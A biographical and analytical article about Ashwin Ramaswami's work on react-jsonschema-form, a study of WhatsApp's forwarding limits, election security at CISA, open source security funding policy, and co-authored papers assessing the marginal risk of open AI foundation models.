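# Ashwin Ramaswami: work in open source security, AI governance research and politics

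## Computer science at Stanford and law at Georgetown

Ashwin Ramaswami is an American software engineer with a computer science degree from Stanford University and a law degree from Georgetown University. He co-founded Corridor, which secures AI-written code and joined the AI coding company Cognition in October 2026. Before that, he worked on election security for the US government, wrote on open source software and AI policy, and lost a race for the Georgia State Senate in 2024.

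Some author notes are out of date and still describe him as a law student. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, and Technical.ly, a technology news site, both have pages titled *Ashwin Ramaswami* that describe him as a candidate for the J.D., the standard American law degree. Stanford University's *Ashwin Ramaswami*, his profile as an affiliate of the computer scientist Percy Liang's programme, lists the degree as completed.

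Ramaswami almost certainly received his law degree in 2024, though that year is inferred. In July 2023 Georgetown Law's *Meet Our Students* (2023) introduced him as a "rising 3L", a student about to start the third and final year. His author note in Gordon-Tapiero, Ohm and Ramaswami's *Fact and Friction* (2023), a law review article, reads "JD Candidate, 2024". The timing of his bar exam also fits. In a personal essay, *The worlds that took shape* (2025), he writes that his campaign made him put off the Georgia exam by a year, and that he sat it on 29 July 2025 and passed. The pass is self-reported, and he does not mention taking the oath also required for admission to practise.

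### Forms, and the people who maintain them

Ramaswami grew up in Johns Creek, Georgia. He graduated from high school in 2017 and from Stanford in 2021, according to BallotReady's *Ashwin Ramaswami*, a profile for voters in the 2024 election.

Ramaswami says he built his first real product in high school, when the local centre of Chinmaya Mission, a Hindu religious charity, asked him to modernise its online registration. That led to work for the global organisation in India, where he wrote a framework that other centres could use to collect registrations and payments. In late 2025 he said the system was eight years old and had handled tens of thousands of registrations and millions of dollars, though no outside count has turned up. He says he learned from it to listen to users and maintain software for the long term.

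A framework makes sense here because every event needs a slightly different form. One form collects a child's age, another a choice of session, and a third a donation. A general program can generate each form from a description of the information it should collect, so a programmer doesn't have to write a new one by hand for every event.

react-jsonschema-form, the project with the best public record of Ramaswami's early programming, does exactly this. It is open source software, which means that anyone may read, use and change its code under its licence. React is a widely used toolkit for building web pages, and JSON Schema is a standard notation for describing data. A programmer might hand the library this description:

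```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["name"],
  "properties": {
    "name":    { "type": "string",  "title": "Full name" },
    "age":     { "type": "integer", "title": "Age", "minimum": 5 },
    "session": { "type": "string",  "title": "Session",
                 "enum": ["Morning", "Afternoon"] }
  }
}
```

The library turns it into a web page with a text box labelled "Full name", a number field labelled "Age" and a menu offering "Morning" and "Afternoon". If a visitor leaves the name blank or enters an age of 3, the library shows an error and holds the form back. If the answers fit the description, it passes them on to the rest of the website as tidy data. To add a question, the programmer adds a line to the description and leaves the page itself alone. (Whether the Chinmaya Mission system ran on this library Ramaswami does not say in the essay.)

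According to Ecosyste.ms, a service that compiles statistics on open source projects, he had made 199 of the project's 1,985 commits, or recorded changes to the code, as of 2026. The project's 402 contributors averaged fewer than five commits each. Only two people had made more than he had, with 427 and 279, while an automated account that updates the library's components had made 230. Commits are a crude measure, since one may fix a spelling mistake and another may rewrite a whole module, but 199 of them is still a substantial contribution.

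Strangers can propose changes to a project like this, but a maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, reviews them, decides which ones go in, and releases new versions. The labels on the project's reported issues give a fair picture of the work. Of 719 issues in the Ecosyste.ms listing, 340 are labeled "bug" and 200 "question", while 174 still need sorting and 158 are candidates for closing. Before changing any code, a maintainer has to work out whether the library is broken or the user has misunderstood it. Another label is "needs reproducible example", because a fault is hard to fix if the maintainer can't see it happen.

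The harder decisions concern design, because JSON Schema defines which data are valid but not how a form should look. If a description allows either an email address or a phone number, the maintainer has to decide whether the visitor should see both boxes or a menu that switches between them. Another decision is whether a field's default value should come back after the visitor deletes it. The project has labels for both kinds of problem. It also has one for "breaking change", an improvement that would force existing users to rewrite their own code, and the maintainer has to weigh the benefit against the annoyance to those users. Issues have taken about a year to close on average over the project's life, though only 18 days in the latest year on record.

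Other people's websites depend on how well maintainers do this. Ecosyste.ms recorded about 2.2 million downloads of the library's core package in one month of early 2026, and 1,772 code repositories that relied on it. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. In a hypothetical vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit, the library might copy a field's title onto the page without checking it. Someone able to edit the description could then hide a small program in the title and read whatever visitors typed. Every site using the faulty version would have the flaw, including sites whose owners had never heard of the library, until a maintainer released a fix and the site's programmers installed it.

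The earliest academic paper listed in *Ashwin Ramaswami*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, is *Prototyping Biotic Games and Interactive Experiments with JavaScript*, on which he is fourth of five authors. It appeared in the 2018 proceedings of CHI, a major conference on how people use computers. Biotic games are games in which the player acts on living organisms, typically microbes under a microscope. JavaScript, the everyday language of web pages, is appealing for this work because far more people can write it than can program laboratory equipment. Ramaswami was less than a year out of high school, and his part in the work is not documented.

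### Courts and consumer protection

He started at Georgetown in 2021. He told Georgetown Law that he enrolled because technology "is not built in a vacuum" and he wanted to understand the law, policy and power around it. He kept programming, and says he held nearly seven jobs at one point in his two and a half years in Washington, a load he calls unsustainable. The jobs included election security at the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and grant-making at Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

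His best documented law school post is the Fritz Family Fellowship, a Georgetown programme for interdisciplinary work. According to Georgetown University, he researched the opportunities and challenges of bringing public technology methods into the justice system. As a fellow, he helped set up the Judicial Innovation Fellowship, which placed technologists and designers in state, local and tribal courts for a year to make the courts easier for ordinary people to use. Tanina Rostain, the Georgetown law professor who co-founded it, said in Georgetown Law's launch announcement that courts "are failing users and the public every day".

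Ramaswami worked under the programme's director, Jason Tashea. He researched how to structure the fellowship, helped design the application and review process for fellows and courts, and helped plan the programme's overall goals. In February 2023 he posted a call for applicants, *Judicial Innovation Fellowship* (2023), to the mailing list of I Am The Cavalry, a volunteer group of security researchers. In it he described cybersecurity for courts as a "major but neglected part of access to justice". A court that loses its filing system to an attack cannot hear an eviction case or issue a protective order on time. He also wrote about the programme for Technical.ly.

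LawNext's *Cofounder Jason Tashea on the First Year and Uncertain Future of Georgetown's First of Its Kind Judicial Innovation Fellowship* (2024) reported that the fellowship had placed three fellows in courts in Kansas, Tennessee and Utah, and called the placements successful. It also reported that the programme's future was in doubt as the first group neared its end in August 2024. Several foundations funded the programme, and Georgetown Law names Schmidt Futures among them. Ramaswami was an analyst at Schmidt Futures in the same period, but there is no record of whether he had any part in that grant.

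His other legal fellowship is less well documented. BallotReady lists him as an ABA Steiger Fellow in the office of the Georgia Attorney General in 2023. The American Bar Association's Steiger fellowships place law students in the consumer protection work of state attorneys general, so he presumably worked in that division. Candidate profiles tend to repeat what the candidate has supplied, so this listing is close to his own account, and there is no public record of the cases he worked on.

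### Reverse engineering WhatsApp

Ramaswami writes that he co-authored his first law review article "because I knew how to reverse engineer WhatsApp", which means working out how the app functions without its maker's plans. The article, *Fact and Friction*, appeared in the UC Davis Law Review in November 2023. His co-authors were Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, a postdoctoral fellow at Georgetown, and Paul Ohm, a law professor there. *Fact and Friction* describes a team of legal and technical scholars, but its introduction does not say who did what, so his explanation is plausible but rests on his own account.

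The article examines whether governments could fight false news by requiring platforms to add obstacles that slow users down. Legal scholars call such obstacles friction. The standard physical example is a speed bump, which leaves the road open but makes a driver on autopilot pay attention. Online, the hope is that people who would share a story by reflex will consider it first if sharing takes more effort. Platforms have adopted most friction voluntarily so far, but lawmakers have begun to take an interest. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues cite a proposed US law that would make platforms interrupt a newsfeed after about three minutes' worth of scrolling.

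After false stories on WhatsApp contributed to mob violence and disrupted elections, the company restricted forwarding in stages from 2018 and was widely praised for it. Under the strictest version, introduced in 2020, a message that had been forwarded more than five times could be passed on to only one chat at a time, down from five (MacRumors, 2020). Mass forwarding remained possible but became tedious, since reaching 100 chats now took 100 rounds of forwarding instead of 20.

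Journalists, policymakers and academics held this up as a model, but according to Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues, nobody had closely examined how it worked. The researchers used the app as an ordinary person would and recorded how it behaved (behavioural analysis), studied its code without running it (static analysis), and observed the code while it ran (dynamic analysis).

The team found that many of WhatsApp's claims about the system were accurate. They also found that, with only modest technical skill, they could bypass both the mechanism that tracks how often a message has been forwarded and the limits that depend on that count. This is possible because WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its own servers cannot read them. The app on each user's device therefore has to do the counting and limiting, and a user can alter or replace the app. The team found third-party apps in public code repositories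 that already ignored the controls, and they report evidence that significant numbers of people use such tools. They judged that a browser extension that let anyone evade every limit would be very easy to write. They told WhatsApp before they published.

How much this matters depends on who spreads false news. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who pass on a rumour without knowing it is false, from "superusers", who create and push disinformation deliberately. The limits probably slow the first group and barely affect the second. They protect less than the praise suggested, but they still have some value, because a propagandist with a modified app can send a story to thousands of chats, but it must then spread through people with the normal app. Finding out how much slower it spreads would require measuring actual messages, since breaking into the mechanism cannot show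 this.

The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so WhatsApp may limit forwarding as it likes. A law ordering it to do so has to survive in court, and American courts judge laws that single out speech for its content far more strictly than laws that treat all speech alike. A ban on forwarding false claims about vaccines would require officials to decide what is false, whereas a cap on forwarding applies equally to a hoax and a family recipe. The article builds on Frischmann and Benesch's *Friction-In-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, which likens mandatory friction to the rules that courts already accept on when, where and how people may speak, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues conclude that content-neutral friction is "likely to withstand First Amendment scrutiny".

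"Likely" seems about right, but there are two difficulties. First, courts consider why a legislature passed a law as well as its wording, so opponents could argue that a forwarding cap openly aimed at false news targets particular speech despite its neutral wording. Second, even a neutral restriction on speech has to serve an important public interest without burdening much more speech than it needs to. A platform's lawyers could use the article's own technical work to argue that the cap burdens every honest user while the worst offenders install a different app. The best reply is that the cap slows ordinary users, but that needs evidence.

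Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues therefore advise regulators to understand the code before they write a rule about it, and to check whether the friction works and on whom. They point out that friction is adjustable, as when WhatsApp lowered its limit from five chats to one, so a regulator can start with a light requirement and tighten it. They also expect skilled users to keep finding ways around it, so a legislature that mandates friction has to decide how long it is willing to keep responding.

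## Open source security policy and election security at CISA

Ramaswami worked for two employers at once between 2021 and 2023. He worked on election security at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, and on open source policy at Plaintext Group, a team inside Schmidt Futures. The Schmidt Futures page *Plaintext Group* says the team set out to turn technical concepts into "plain text" for policymakers. Ramaswami's biographies from the Knight First Amendment Institute and Stanford University both describe the CISA job as election security, with Stanford adding cybersecurity in general, and neither mentions open source policy work there.

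### Scanning election websites

BallotReady lists Ramaswami as an "IT Specialist (INFOSEC)", short for information security, from 2020 to 2023. The Org, a career-profile website, dates the job from June 2020 to December 2023. According to an NBC News report carried by NBC Los Angeles during his 2024 campaign, he began as an intern while at Stanford and stayed on as a paid, part-time employee through law school.

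State and local officials run American elections in thousands of separate jurisdictions, and CISA can only offer them help. GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted who accepted it in 2018 and 2019. CISA was continuously scanning internet-facing systems for 40 states but only 161 local jurisdictions. It had tested systems remotely for four states and 44 localities, and had supplied educational posters to 1,202 localities. The state officials GAO interviewed were generally satisfied, so the problem was mostly that the great majority of local offices had never signed up for a scan.

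CISA avoided this problem by piloting a tool called Crossfeed without waiting for them to sign up. The agency began the pilot in 2020 with the Defense Digital Service, a technology team at the Pentagon, according to CISA's *Crossfeed*. The tool mostly worked passively, gathering what other services had already recorded about a website and reading its public pages as a search engine would. If those records show that a county's results page runs on an old version of a web server with a known flaw, CISA can warn the county without probing its machines. Passive evidence is weaker than a direct test, because the county may have repaired the flaw in a way the records don't show. CISA therefore also ran a small "active" pilot that queried machines directly, with the owners' permission. It ended that part on 1 October 2021 and kept limited passive scanning.

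Ramaswami almost certainly contributed to Crossfeed, but how much is less clear. An older profile on The Org credits him with launching and managing the pilot and running a small team of contractors and developers. NBC's account of a program to help local officials protect their websites is consistent with this. But Jack Cable, a CISA colleague and later his co-founder, says on his website that he created the tool himself, and his AI Engineer conference biography credits him with leading its development. The accounts are compatible if Cable built the first version and Ramaswami ran part of the pilot. "Launching" still seems to overstate the role of someone who arrived that summer as an intern. CISA's history of the pilot doesn't name anyone.

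The size of the pilot is also uncertain. Cable says the pilot assessed all 50 states and more than 2,500 counties before the 2020 election. Shortly before that election, Bob Kolasky, a senior CISA official, said the agency was working with state officials who had "encouraged us" to scan and that it had no plan to "scale up" at that stage, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA 'passive' scanning pilot for election systems aims to find unpatched vulnerabilities*. Both accounts could be true, since passive scanning needs no permission, but Cable is the only source for the state and county figures.

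Other parts of CISA's election work that autumn had little to do with code. GCN (2020) reported that the agency held weekly calls, some of them classified, with state and local officials and was watching for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Kolasky said CISA had seen no sustained campaign likely to affect the results. In *How We Can Take On Election Deniers and Prevent Another Jan. 6*, Ramaswami describes his part as "partnering with states to find and fix cyber vulnerabilities in election systems".

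There is much less information about his work on the 2022 election. Ramaswami told voters he had worked on it, in a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, and the Asian American Advocacy Fund repeated the claim when it endorsed him. Neither the statement nor the endorsement describes what he did. The active part of Crossfeed was over by then, so the most likely candidate is the "vulnerability notifications" that The Org says he managed.

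### A catalogue, two funds and a federal center

Ramaswami published his main policy proposal, *Securing Open Source Software at the Source* (Ramaswami, 2021), on 11 June 2021, about a year into his job at CISA. It begins with how much depends on open source. The software company Synopsys had found open source components in 98% of the codebases it audited. Open source made up 75% of the audited code, up from 36% in 2015.

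Much of that code depends on volunteers, and security is the work they least enjoy. In a 2020 survey by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, unpaid maintainers said security fixes were among the contributions they most wanted from outsiders, but outsiders were least interested in providing them. Maintainers preferred building features, and security work was described in the survey as a "soul-withering chore". In a 2018 survey, 44% of maintainers said they had never audited their code for security.

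These figures are better evidence that security work goes undone than of why it does. Ramaswami stresses that volunteers "do not always prioritize security", yet the article he cites for the 44% figure is headlined "Open source maintainers want to be secure, but 70% lack skills". Paying someone else to do the work solves the problem if maintainers are reluctant, but training might be cheaper if they lack the skills.

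He asks the government first to find out which components matter. CISA's risk management centre would identify the software that critical infrastructure depends on, and NIST, the federal standards agency, would write guidelines for judging how critical and how vulnerable each component is. Officials would publish the results in a catalogue and keep it up to date. An example from his report, OpenSSL, illustrates the criteria he suggests. OpenSSL is a library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In 2014 its developers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let an attacker send a request with a false length and receive a chunk of the server's memory, which sometimes contained passwords. According to the report, about 500,000 websites were exposed.

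| Suggested criterion | OpenSSL just before Heartbleed |
|---|---|
| Number of users | Very high: about 17% of internet servers, by Ramaswami's figure |
| Complexity of the code | High, and in a language where small memory errors can leak data |
| Full-time developers | Very few, with volunteers maintaining it |
| Use by government agencies | Probably wide, since agencies run secure websites too |
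| Use in infrastructure sectors | Probably wide, for the same reason |
| Downloads and updates | Hard to read, because operating systems include it and users never download it separately |

OpenSSL ranks near the top however one weighs the rows, but harder cases need weights, and Ramaswami proposes none. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is critical because it has a vast number of users, but it isn't neglected, since a large workforce is paid to maintain it. A small library with one tired maintainer may be neglected, but it is critical only if something important depends on it.

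Congress would then pay for improvements through two funds. An emergency fund would cover short, narrow security jobs, such as rewards for finding serious flaws or grants to repair and harden particular software. A second fund would pay for education and research that help open source as a whole, such as a study of how developers choose and track the components they build on. Ramaswami's model for the emergency grants is the Django Fellowship, which pays developers to sort bug reports and manage security releases for a popular web toolkit. The fellowship is an odd fit because it pays for steady upkeep, which a "short-term and narrowly scoped" fund would leave out. His conclusion calls for funding "ongoing maintenance", but neither fund clearly covers it.

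A new Center for Open Source Software Infrastructure and Security would run all this. Ramaswami wanted Congress to create it in the defence authorisation act for 2022, the annual bill that sets military policy and often carries other measures. The center could sit in either CISA or the Homeland Security department's advanced research agency, which had experience making grants. The bipartisan Cyberspace Solarium Commission had outlined the research agency option. The report lists Ramaswami only as a Plaintext Group researcher and does not mention that he also worked for CISA. It does not estimate the center's cost.

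### Should the public pay?

Ramaswami argues for public funding by comparing open source software to roads and bridges, which nobody expects companies and charities to maintain alone. His best evidence comes from the European Commission, which had funded an inventory of critical open source software and rewards for finding flaws. The rewards led to fixes for dozens of serious flaws. He also cites a 200% return on investment in GeoNode, an open source mapping project, but that figure measures economic value and has little to do with security. To show that others shared the idea, he cites a Brookings article by Frank Nagle of Harvard and an Atlantic Council report led by Trey Herr. This support is less independent than it looks, because both men endorsed his own report.

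Open source developers had mixed views of *Securing Open Source Software at the Source* on the forum of Sustain, a group concerned with how such projects survive. One thought government grants were too slow and bureaucratic for the way open source works. Another, involved in a Linux Foundation effort to measure the health of projects, said the request for money might be premature because nobody yet knew enough to direct it well. He would have spent first on network defences around critical systems, which protect both open and proprietary software. Vicky Risk, a product manager, favoured free automated testing services, which require almost no work from maintainers. Another commenter disliked the suggestion that volunteers neglect security.

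The objection about missing information is a good argument for the catalogue and against moving quickly to the funds. Automated testing is probably the cheapest alternative, though somebody still has to fix the problems it finds. Someone on Plaintext Group's side replied that the aim had always been to send volunteers more public money, and that they had picked this proposal as "low-hanging fruit" because the Solarium Commission had already recommended it.

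Congress did not create the center. According to the same reply, the House included the language in its version of the defence bill, the Senate did not, and negotiators left it out of the final text.

### Log4Shell and the Schmidt op-ed

Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, became public in December 2021. Log4j is a free tool that programs use to record events, such as login attempts. Since 2013 it had contained a feature that treated certain text as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. If an attacker typed such text into a website's login form and Log4j recorded it, the server could download and run the attacker's program. Brookings' *Strengthening digital infrastructure* reports over 800,000 attacks within 72 hours, well before most organisations could install a fix, and estimates that tens of millions of devices were exposed. Axios' *Feds to offer new support to open-source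 developers* (2024) gives a figure of hundreds of millions of systems.

The episode supported Ramaswami's argument, since volunteers maintained Log4j and the flaw had been in the code for eight years. It also supported the advocates of network defences, because a server that cannot connect to unknown computers cannot download the attacker's program, even if it runs the flawed version of Log4j.

In January 2022 The Wall Street Journal published "Protect Open-Source Software", an op-ed that Ramaswami says he drafted for Eric Schmidt. The byline names Schmidt and Frank Long, Plaintext Group's founding research lead, and a note at the end says that Ramaswami contributed. His claim to have drafted it is believable because the op-ed reuses his 2021 report, including the phrase "maintained and released by people who struggle to monetize their work". It also repeats the report's request to Congress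 for a center to catalogue critical software and fund improvements. The report said that volunteers do not always prioritise security, but the op-ed adds that they may lack the resources to do so and "aren't to blame". The Sustain commenter had raised the same point, though this may be a coincidence.

### Tracing the $2 million

Ramaswami writes that he followed the op-ed with an internal memo on what Schmidt Futures should do, and that it was approved, giving him a $2 million budget at age 22. He says the money was for policy research, direct grants to maintainers, and mapping the dependencies between open source projects. The $2 million figure comes only from his account. For scale, the op-ed had called for a small fraction of a $9.8 billion federal request for civilian cybersecurity, and 1% of that request would have been $98 million.

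The mapping grant from Plaintext Group went to Ecosyste.ms, which Open Source Collective's *Identify, Secure, and Sustain Critical, Open Source Components* (2022) announced in June 2022. (The service also counts Ramaswami's own commits to react-jsonschema-form.) A dependency is a component that another program needs to run, and components have dependencies of their own, so a company could be using Log4j without having chosen it. The sites that distribute software often keep dependency data to themselves as a commercial advantage. Ecosyste.ms gathers it from many sources and publishes it, which is close to the first step of the catalogue Ramaswami wanted from the government. Ecosyste.ms was still acknowledging Plaintext Group's support in 2024, after he had left. Its creator, Andrew Nesbitt, says it now answers billions of automated requests a year on infrastructure costing under €1,000 a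 month.

There are two plausible matches for the policy research. The Atlantic Council's *Avoiding the success trap* (2023), which argues for treating open source as infrastructure, lists Schmidt Futures among its funders. A digital infrastructure research fund also lists Schmidt Futures as a funder, and Lynch (2023) shared its call for proposals with librarians and technologists in *Digital Infrastructure Insights Fund 2023 Request for Proposals*. Neither credits Ramaswami or his budget.

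The evidence for grants to maintainers is weak. Plaintext Group's *Announcing the Open Source Software Virtual Incubator* invited ideas and offered up to $10,000 for small projects and $100,000 or more for large ones. Applicants posted their proposals in public so that others could improve them. Chaudhari (2022) advertised the scheme to a security mailing list that March in *Grant Opportunities to Protect Open Source*. When somebody asked about the small grants later that year, the reply was "we haven't been able to get mini-grants through". The project page, Plaintext Group's *Open Source Software Virtual Incubator*, records a shift to federal policy in the second half of 2022 and no funding for additional proposals in 2023. The group archived the page in November 2023, the same month Ramaswami left Schmidt Futures, according to The Org. He may have paid maintainers some other way, but no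 recipient is on record.

### Federal policy after Log4Shell

The federal government was quick to hold meetings on open source security but slow to fund it. Technology companies discussed open source with officials at a White House meeting in January 2022. SiliconANGLE's *Google calls on U.S. government to do more* (2022) reported that Google afterwards called for a public-private list of critical projects, which was much the same as Ramaswami's catalogue. Herr, who had endorsed Ramaswami's report, testified at a Senate hearing the next month and urged senators to secure open source for the long term (Herr (2022), *Responding to and Learning from the Log4Shell Vulnerability*). A House committee held a hearing in May. Google also backed a Securing Open Source Software Act. Ramaswami says he worked with congressional staff on cybersecurity bills in these years, but he does not name any.

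Federal agencies took smaller steps. In 2023 CISA and four other bodies asked the public how the government should set its priorities for open source security, according to Barracuda's *U.S. government seeks open-source software security advice* (2023). In March 2024 CISA held a summit with open source groups, and its director announced a voluntary scheme for sharing information during security incidents (*Keynote by CISA Director Jen Easterly*). The scheme helps maintainers who already have time to respond, but it doesn't give them more time. That October, in recommendations published by CISA (2024), the agency's outside advisers wrote that market share and liability push commercial vendors towards better security, while open source, which comes without a warranty, largely escapes both pressures.

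By 2026 CISA, which led this work, was losing money and staff. President Trump's proposed 2027 budget would cut another $700 million from the agency and could mean 900 more layoffs, according to Clark and Mannix (2026) in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*. The losses have also affected election security, Ramaswami's old field. CISA did issue guidance for protecting voter databases and voting machines before the midterms, as Coker (2026) reported in *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms*. But Johnson (2026), in *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates*, found that state officials were making their own arrangements, partly because they no longer trusted federal directives.

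Companies have instead provided some of the money for open source. *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2026) announced new funding from Google in March 2026. Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes a project to give maintainers advanced AI, because the newest models are now very good at finding unknown flaws, even in some of the most carefully secured systems. Attackers can use such models too, so maintainers, many of them still volunteers, have more flaws to check and less time to fix them.

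## AI governance papers with Stanford and Princeton researchers

Ramaswami co-authored four publications on AI governance between December 2023 and October 2024, mostly with computer scientists at Stanford and Princeton. Three are about AI models that anyone can download and change, which raise some of the same questions as open source software. The fourth proposes protecting outsiders who test AI systems for faults.

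How Ramaswami joined this group is only partly documented. The clearest link is Percy Liang, who co-authored all four publications and directs Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Ramaswami is an affiliate of Liang's programme at Stanford. He writes that he "did AI research at Stanford" during his Washington years, but doesn't name a supervisor or project.

Ramaswami most likely came to these papers through CodaLab Worksheets, a platform from Liang's group where researchers run experiments and share them so that others can repeat them. According to The Org, he was a research assistant there, oversaw changes to its infrastructure and led a development team. That profile cites no sources, so the role needs better confirmation. He also helped design and build GeoMatch, a tool for matching refugees and other immigrants to places to settle, at Stanford's Immigration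 Policy Lab.

There is no record of who invited him to work on the publications or what he wrote. None of the three earlier ones has a statement of contributions, so the author lists are the only evidence of how much he contributed. He is fifth of ten authors on the December 2023 brief, fifth of 25 on a February 2024 paper about open models, and fourth of 23 on the March 2024 paper about testing. He is also fourth of eight on a version of the testing paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. On the 25-author paper, most of the names after his are in alphabetical order, a common way to list people who contributed similar amounts. His place ahead of them suggests that he did more than most, though less than the two lead authors.

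He was running for the Georgia State Senate when the 2024 publications appeared. He says he gave up his other commitments in December 2023, so he had probably finished most of his work on them by then.

### What changes when a developer releases the weights

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's help. A foundation model is called open if its weights are widely available. The developer may still keep the training data secret or forbid some uses, so "open" means less here than in open source software.

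*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, the December 2023 brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, describes model release as a scale from closed to open. Google DeepMind's Flamingo, which nobody outside the company could use, was at the closed end. OpenAI's GPT-4 was available through an online service, but its weights were secret. Meta published the weights of Llama 2, and the research group EleutherAI published weights, code and data for GPT-NeoX.

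The February 2024 paper, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, identifies five properties that set open models apart:

- **Broader access.** Almost anyone can get the weights, because limits on who may download them are hard to enforce. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights soon leaked.
- **Greater customisability.** Users can retrain the model for their own purposes, which includes training away its safety features.
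- **Local use.** A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to the developer.
- **No way to withdraw it.** The developer can stop offering the weights but cannot delete the copies that people already have.
- **Weak monitoring.** The developer normally can't see what users ask the model to do.

The same property often creates both a benefit and a risk. A hospital and a fraudster both have privacy because the developer doesn't see their requests. Customisability lets a university in Thailand improve a model's Thai, but it also lets someone else remove the model's refusal to write threats.

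Small companies can download an open model instead of paying to train one. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that renting the computing to train the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million. They add that open weights help researchers who need to examine a model's internals, although answering some questions, such as where a bias came from, also requires the training data. Bommasani and colleagues report that developers of open models scored an average of 20 percentage points higher than developers of closed models on a 2023 transparency index.

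### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Both publications examine the marginal risk of open models, which is the risk they add beyond closed models and existing technology such as search engines. For example, a model that explains how a dangerous virus spreads adds little risk if an encyclopedia has the same explanation.

A hypothetical phishing campaign shows why the comparison matters. Suppose scammers send 1,000 fake bank emails a day and filters stop 990, so ten get through. If an open model lets the scammers write 2,000 and the filters still catch 99%, 20 get through, and the marginal risk is ten extra emails a day. If a closed chatbot would have written the same emails, the marginal risk relative to closed models is zero. If better filters catch 99.5% of the 2,000, only ten get through, as before.

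Kapoor and colleagues turn this reasoning into six steps and apply them to two threats: automated searches for software vulnerabilities, and altering photographs to make sexual images of people without their consent.

| Step | Finding software vulnerabilities | Making sexual images without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who poses it | Hackers, from individuals to state-backed groups, search code for flaws | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
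| 2. Assess the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one usable flaw | Photo editors and face-swapping tools already produce such images |
| 3. Assess existing defences | Defenders scan their own code, pay for reports of flaws and use several layers of protection | Platforms can remove known images, but the tools are widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | The researchers knew of no successful attack that used an open model this way | Users had adapted open models to depict particular people, with documented harm |
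| 5. Ask how easily defences can adapt | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | The models run on phones and laptops, so stopping their spread is not feasible |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models do not upset the balance | Released models stay in use, and some misuse moves to private or encrypted services |

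"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", a 2024 paper Ramaswami co-wrote with researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other institutions, concluded that the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technology, was low for automated vulnerability detection and considerable for non-consensual intimate images. Both threats existed before open models, so the difference comes mostly from the evidence of how much open models worsen each threat and how easily the added risk can be defended against.

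In their cybersecurity example, the researchers gave ChatGPT, a closed system, and Llama 2, an open model, a short piece of code with a recently disclosed vulnerability. The code copied data into a block of memory without checking that the data would fit, which can let an attacker overwrite whatever is stored next to it. Both systems spotted the problem. This supports the claim that the open model added little beyond the closed one, but it is one easy case. The researchers already knew that the few lines they asked about were faulty, whereas an attacker may have to search millions of lines.

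Closed models may not offer much more protection here. A programmer checking her own code and a criminal checking someone else's can type the same question, so the model's developer struggles to tell them apart. The developer does at least have records of the requests and can ban an account once it learns of an attack.

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to check seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete. The bioweapons study, for instance, did not compare the information from a model with what was already available online. The disinformation study showed that models made propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing it, which may be much larger. Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered all six steps. It found that most of the computer-generated material came from the openly released Stable Diffusion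 family of image models. Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't establish the marginal risk by itself.

### From weak evidence to policy

Bommasani and colleagues conclude from these gaps that governments should collect better evidence before restricting open models, and should often act at later steps between a model's release and the harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so screening people who order genetic sequences may do more good than restricting a chatbot. Social media companies control how far disinformation spreads, whether a person or a model wrote it.

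Some licensing proposals would not have covered many of the image models, the source of the best documented harms. They would have required a licence to train models that use very large amounts of computing, and image models need far less.

Other rules would mainly burden open developers even if they applied to everyone. If a fraudster retrains a downloaded model, holding the original developer liable punishes a company that couldn't see or stop the fraud. Rules on watermarks, hidden patterns that identify machine-written text, would be hard for open developers to follow because users can modify a model to remove the pattern. Copyright law also encouraged developers to keep their training data secret, because publishing it gave potential plaintiffs evidence.

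The brief relates to Ramaswami's earlier work on open source software. It cites a European Commission estimate that about €1 billion of investment in such software had produced €65 billion to €95 billion in economic impact, and says there is no empirical evidence that open source software is less secure than closed software. His 2021 report stressed that volunteers often leave open source code unaudited. The two positions are compatible, since closed code can be neglected too, but the brief is noticeably more optimistic about open source.

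In October 2024, *Science* published an article with the same title and the same ten authors as the brief. It made much the same argument to a larger audience, including that rules written for all AI developers could harm open developers the most.

### Is marginal risk the right test?

The best objection to the test is that it puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Weak evidence of danger is a poor reason to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterward. A government can tighten a rule later if the evidence gets worse, but if someone discovers a better way to retrain the model two years after its release, it will be too late to keep it closed.

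A second problem is that each new open model becomes part of the existing technology against which people judge the next one. If ten successive releases each raise some risk by 5%, each increase looks minor, but together they raise the risk by about 63%. The framework can handle this if the assessor also compares the risk after the latest release with the risk before the first. Kapoor and colleagues allow for different baselines but don't require that one.

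The researchers acknowledge other limits. The framework does not weigh benefits against risks, so it cannot be used to decide whether a developer should release a model. It also covers only known threats and leaves out scenarios in which AI systems escape human control. Several of the researchers worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. This doesn't make the analysis wrong, but it is a reason to examine closely the judgements that favour openness.

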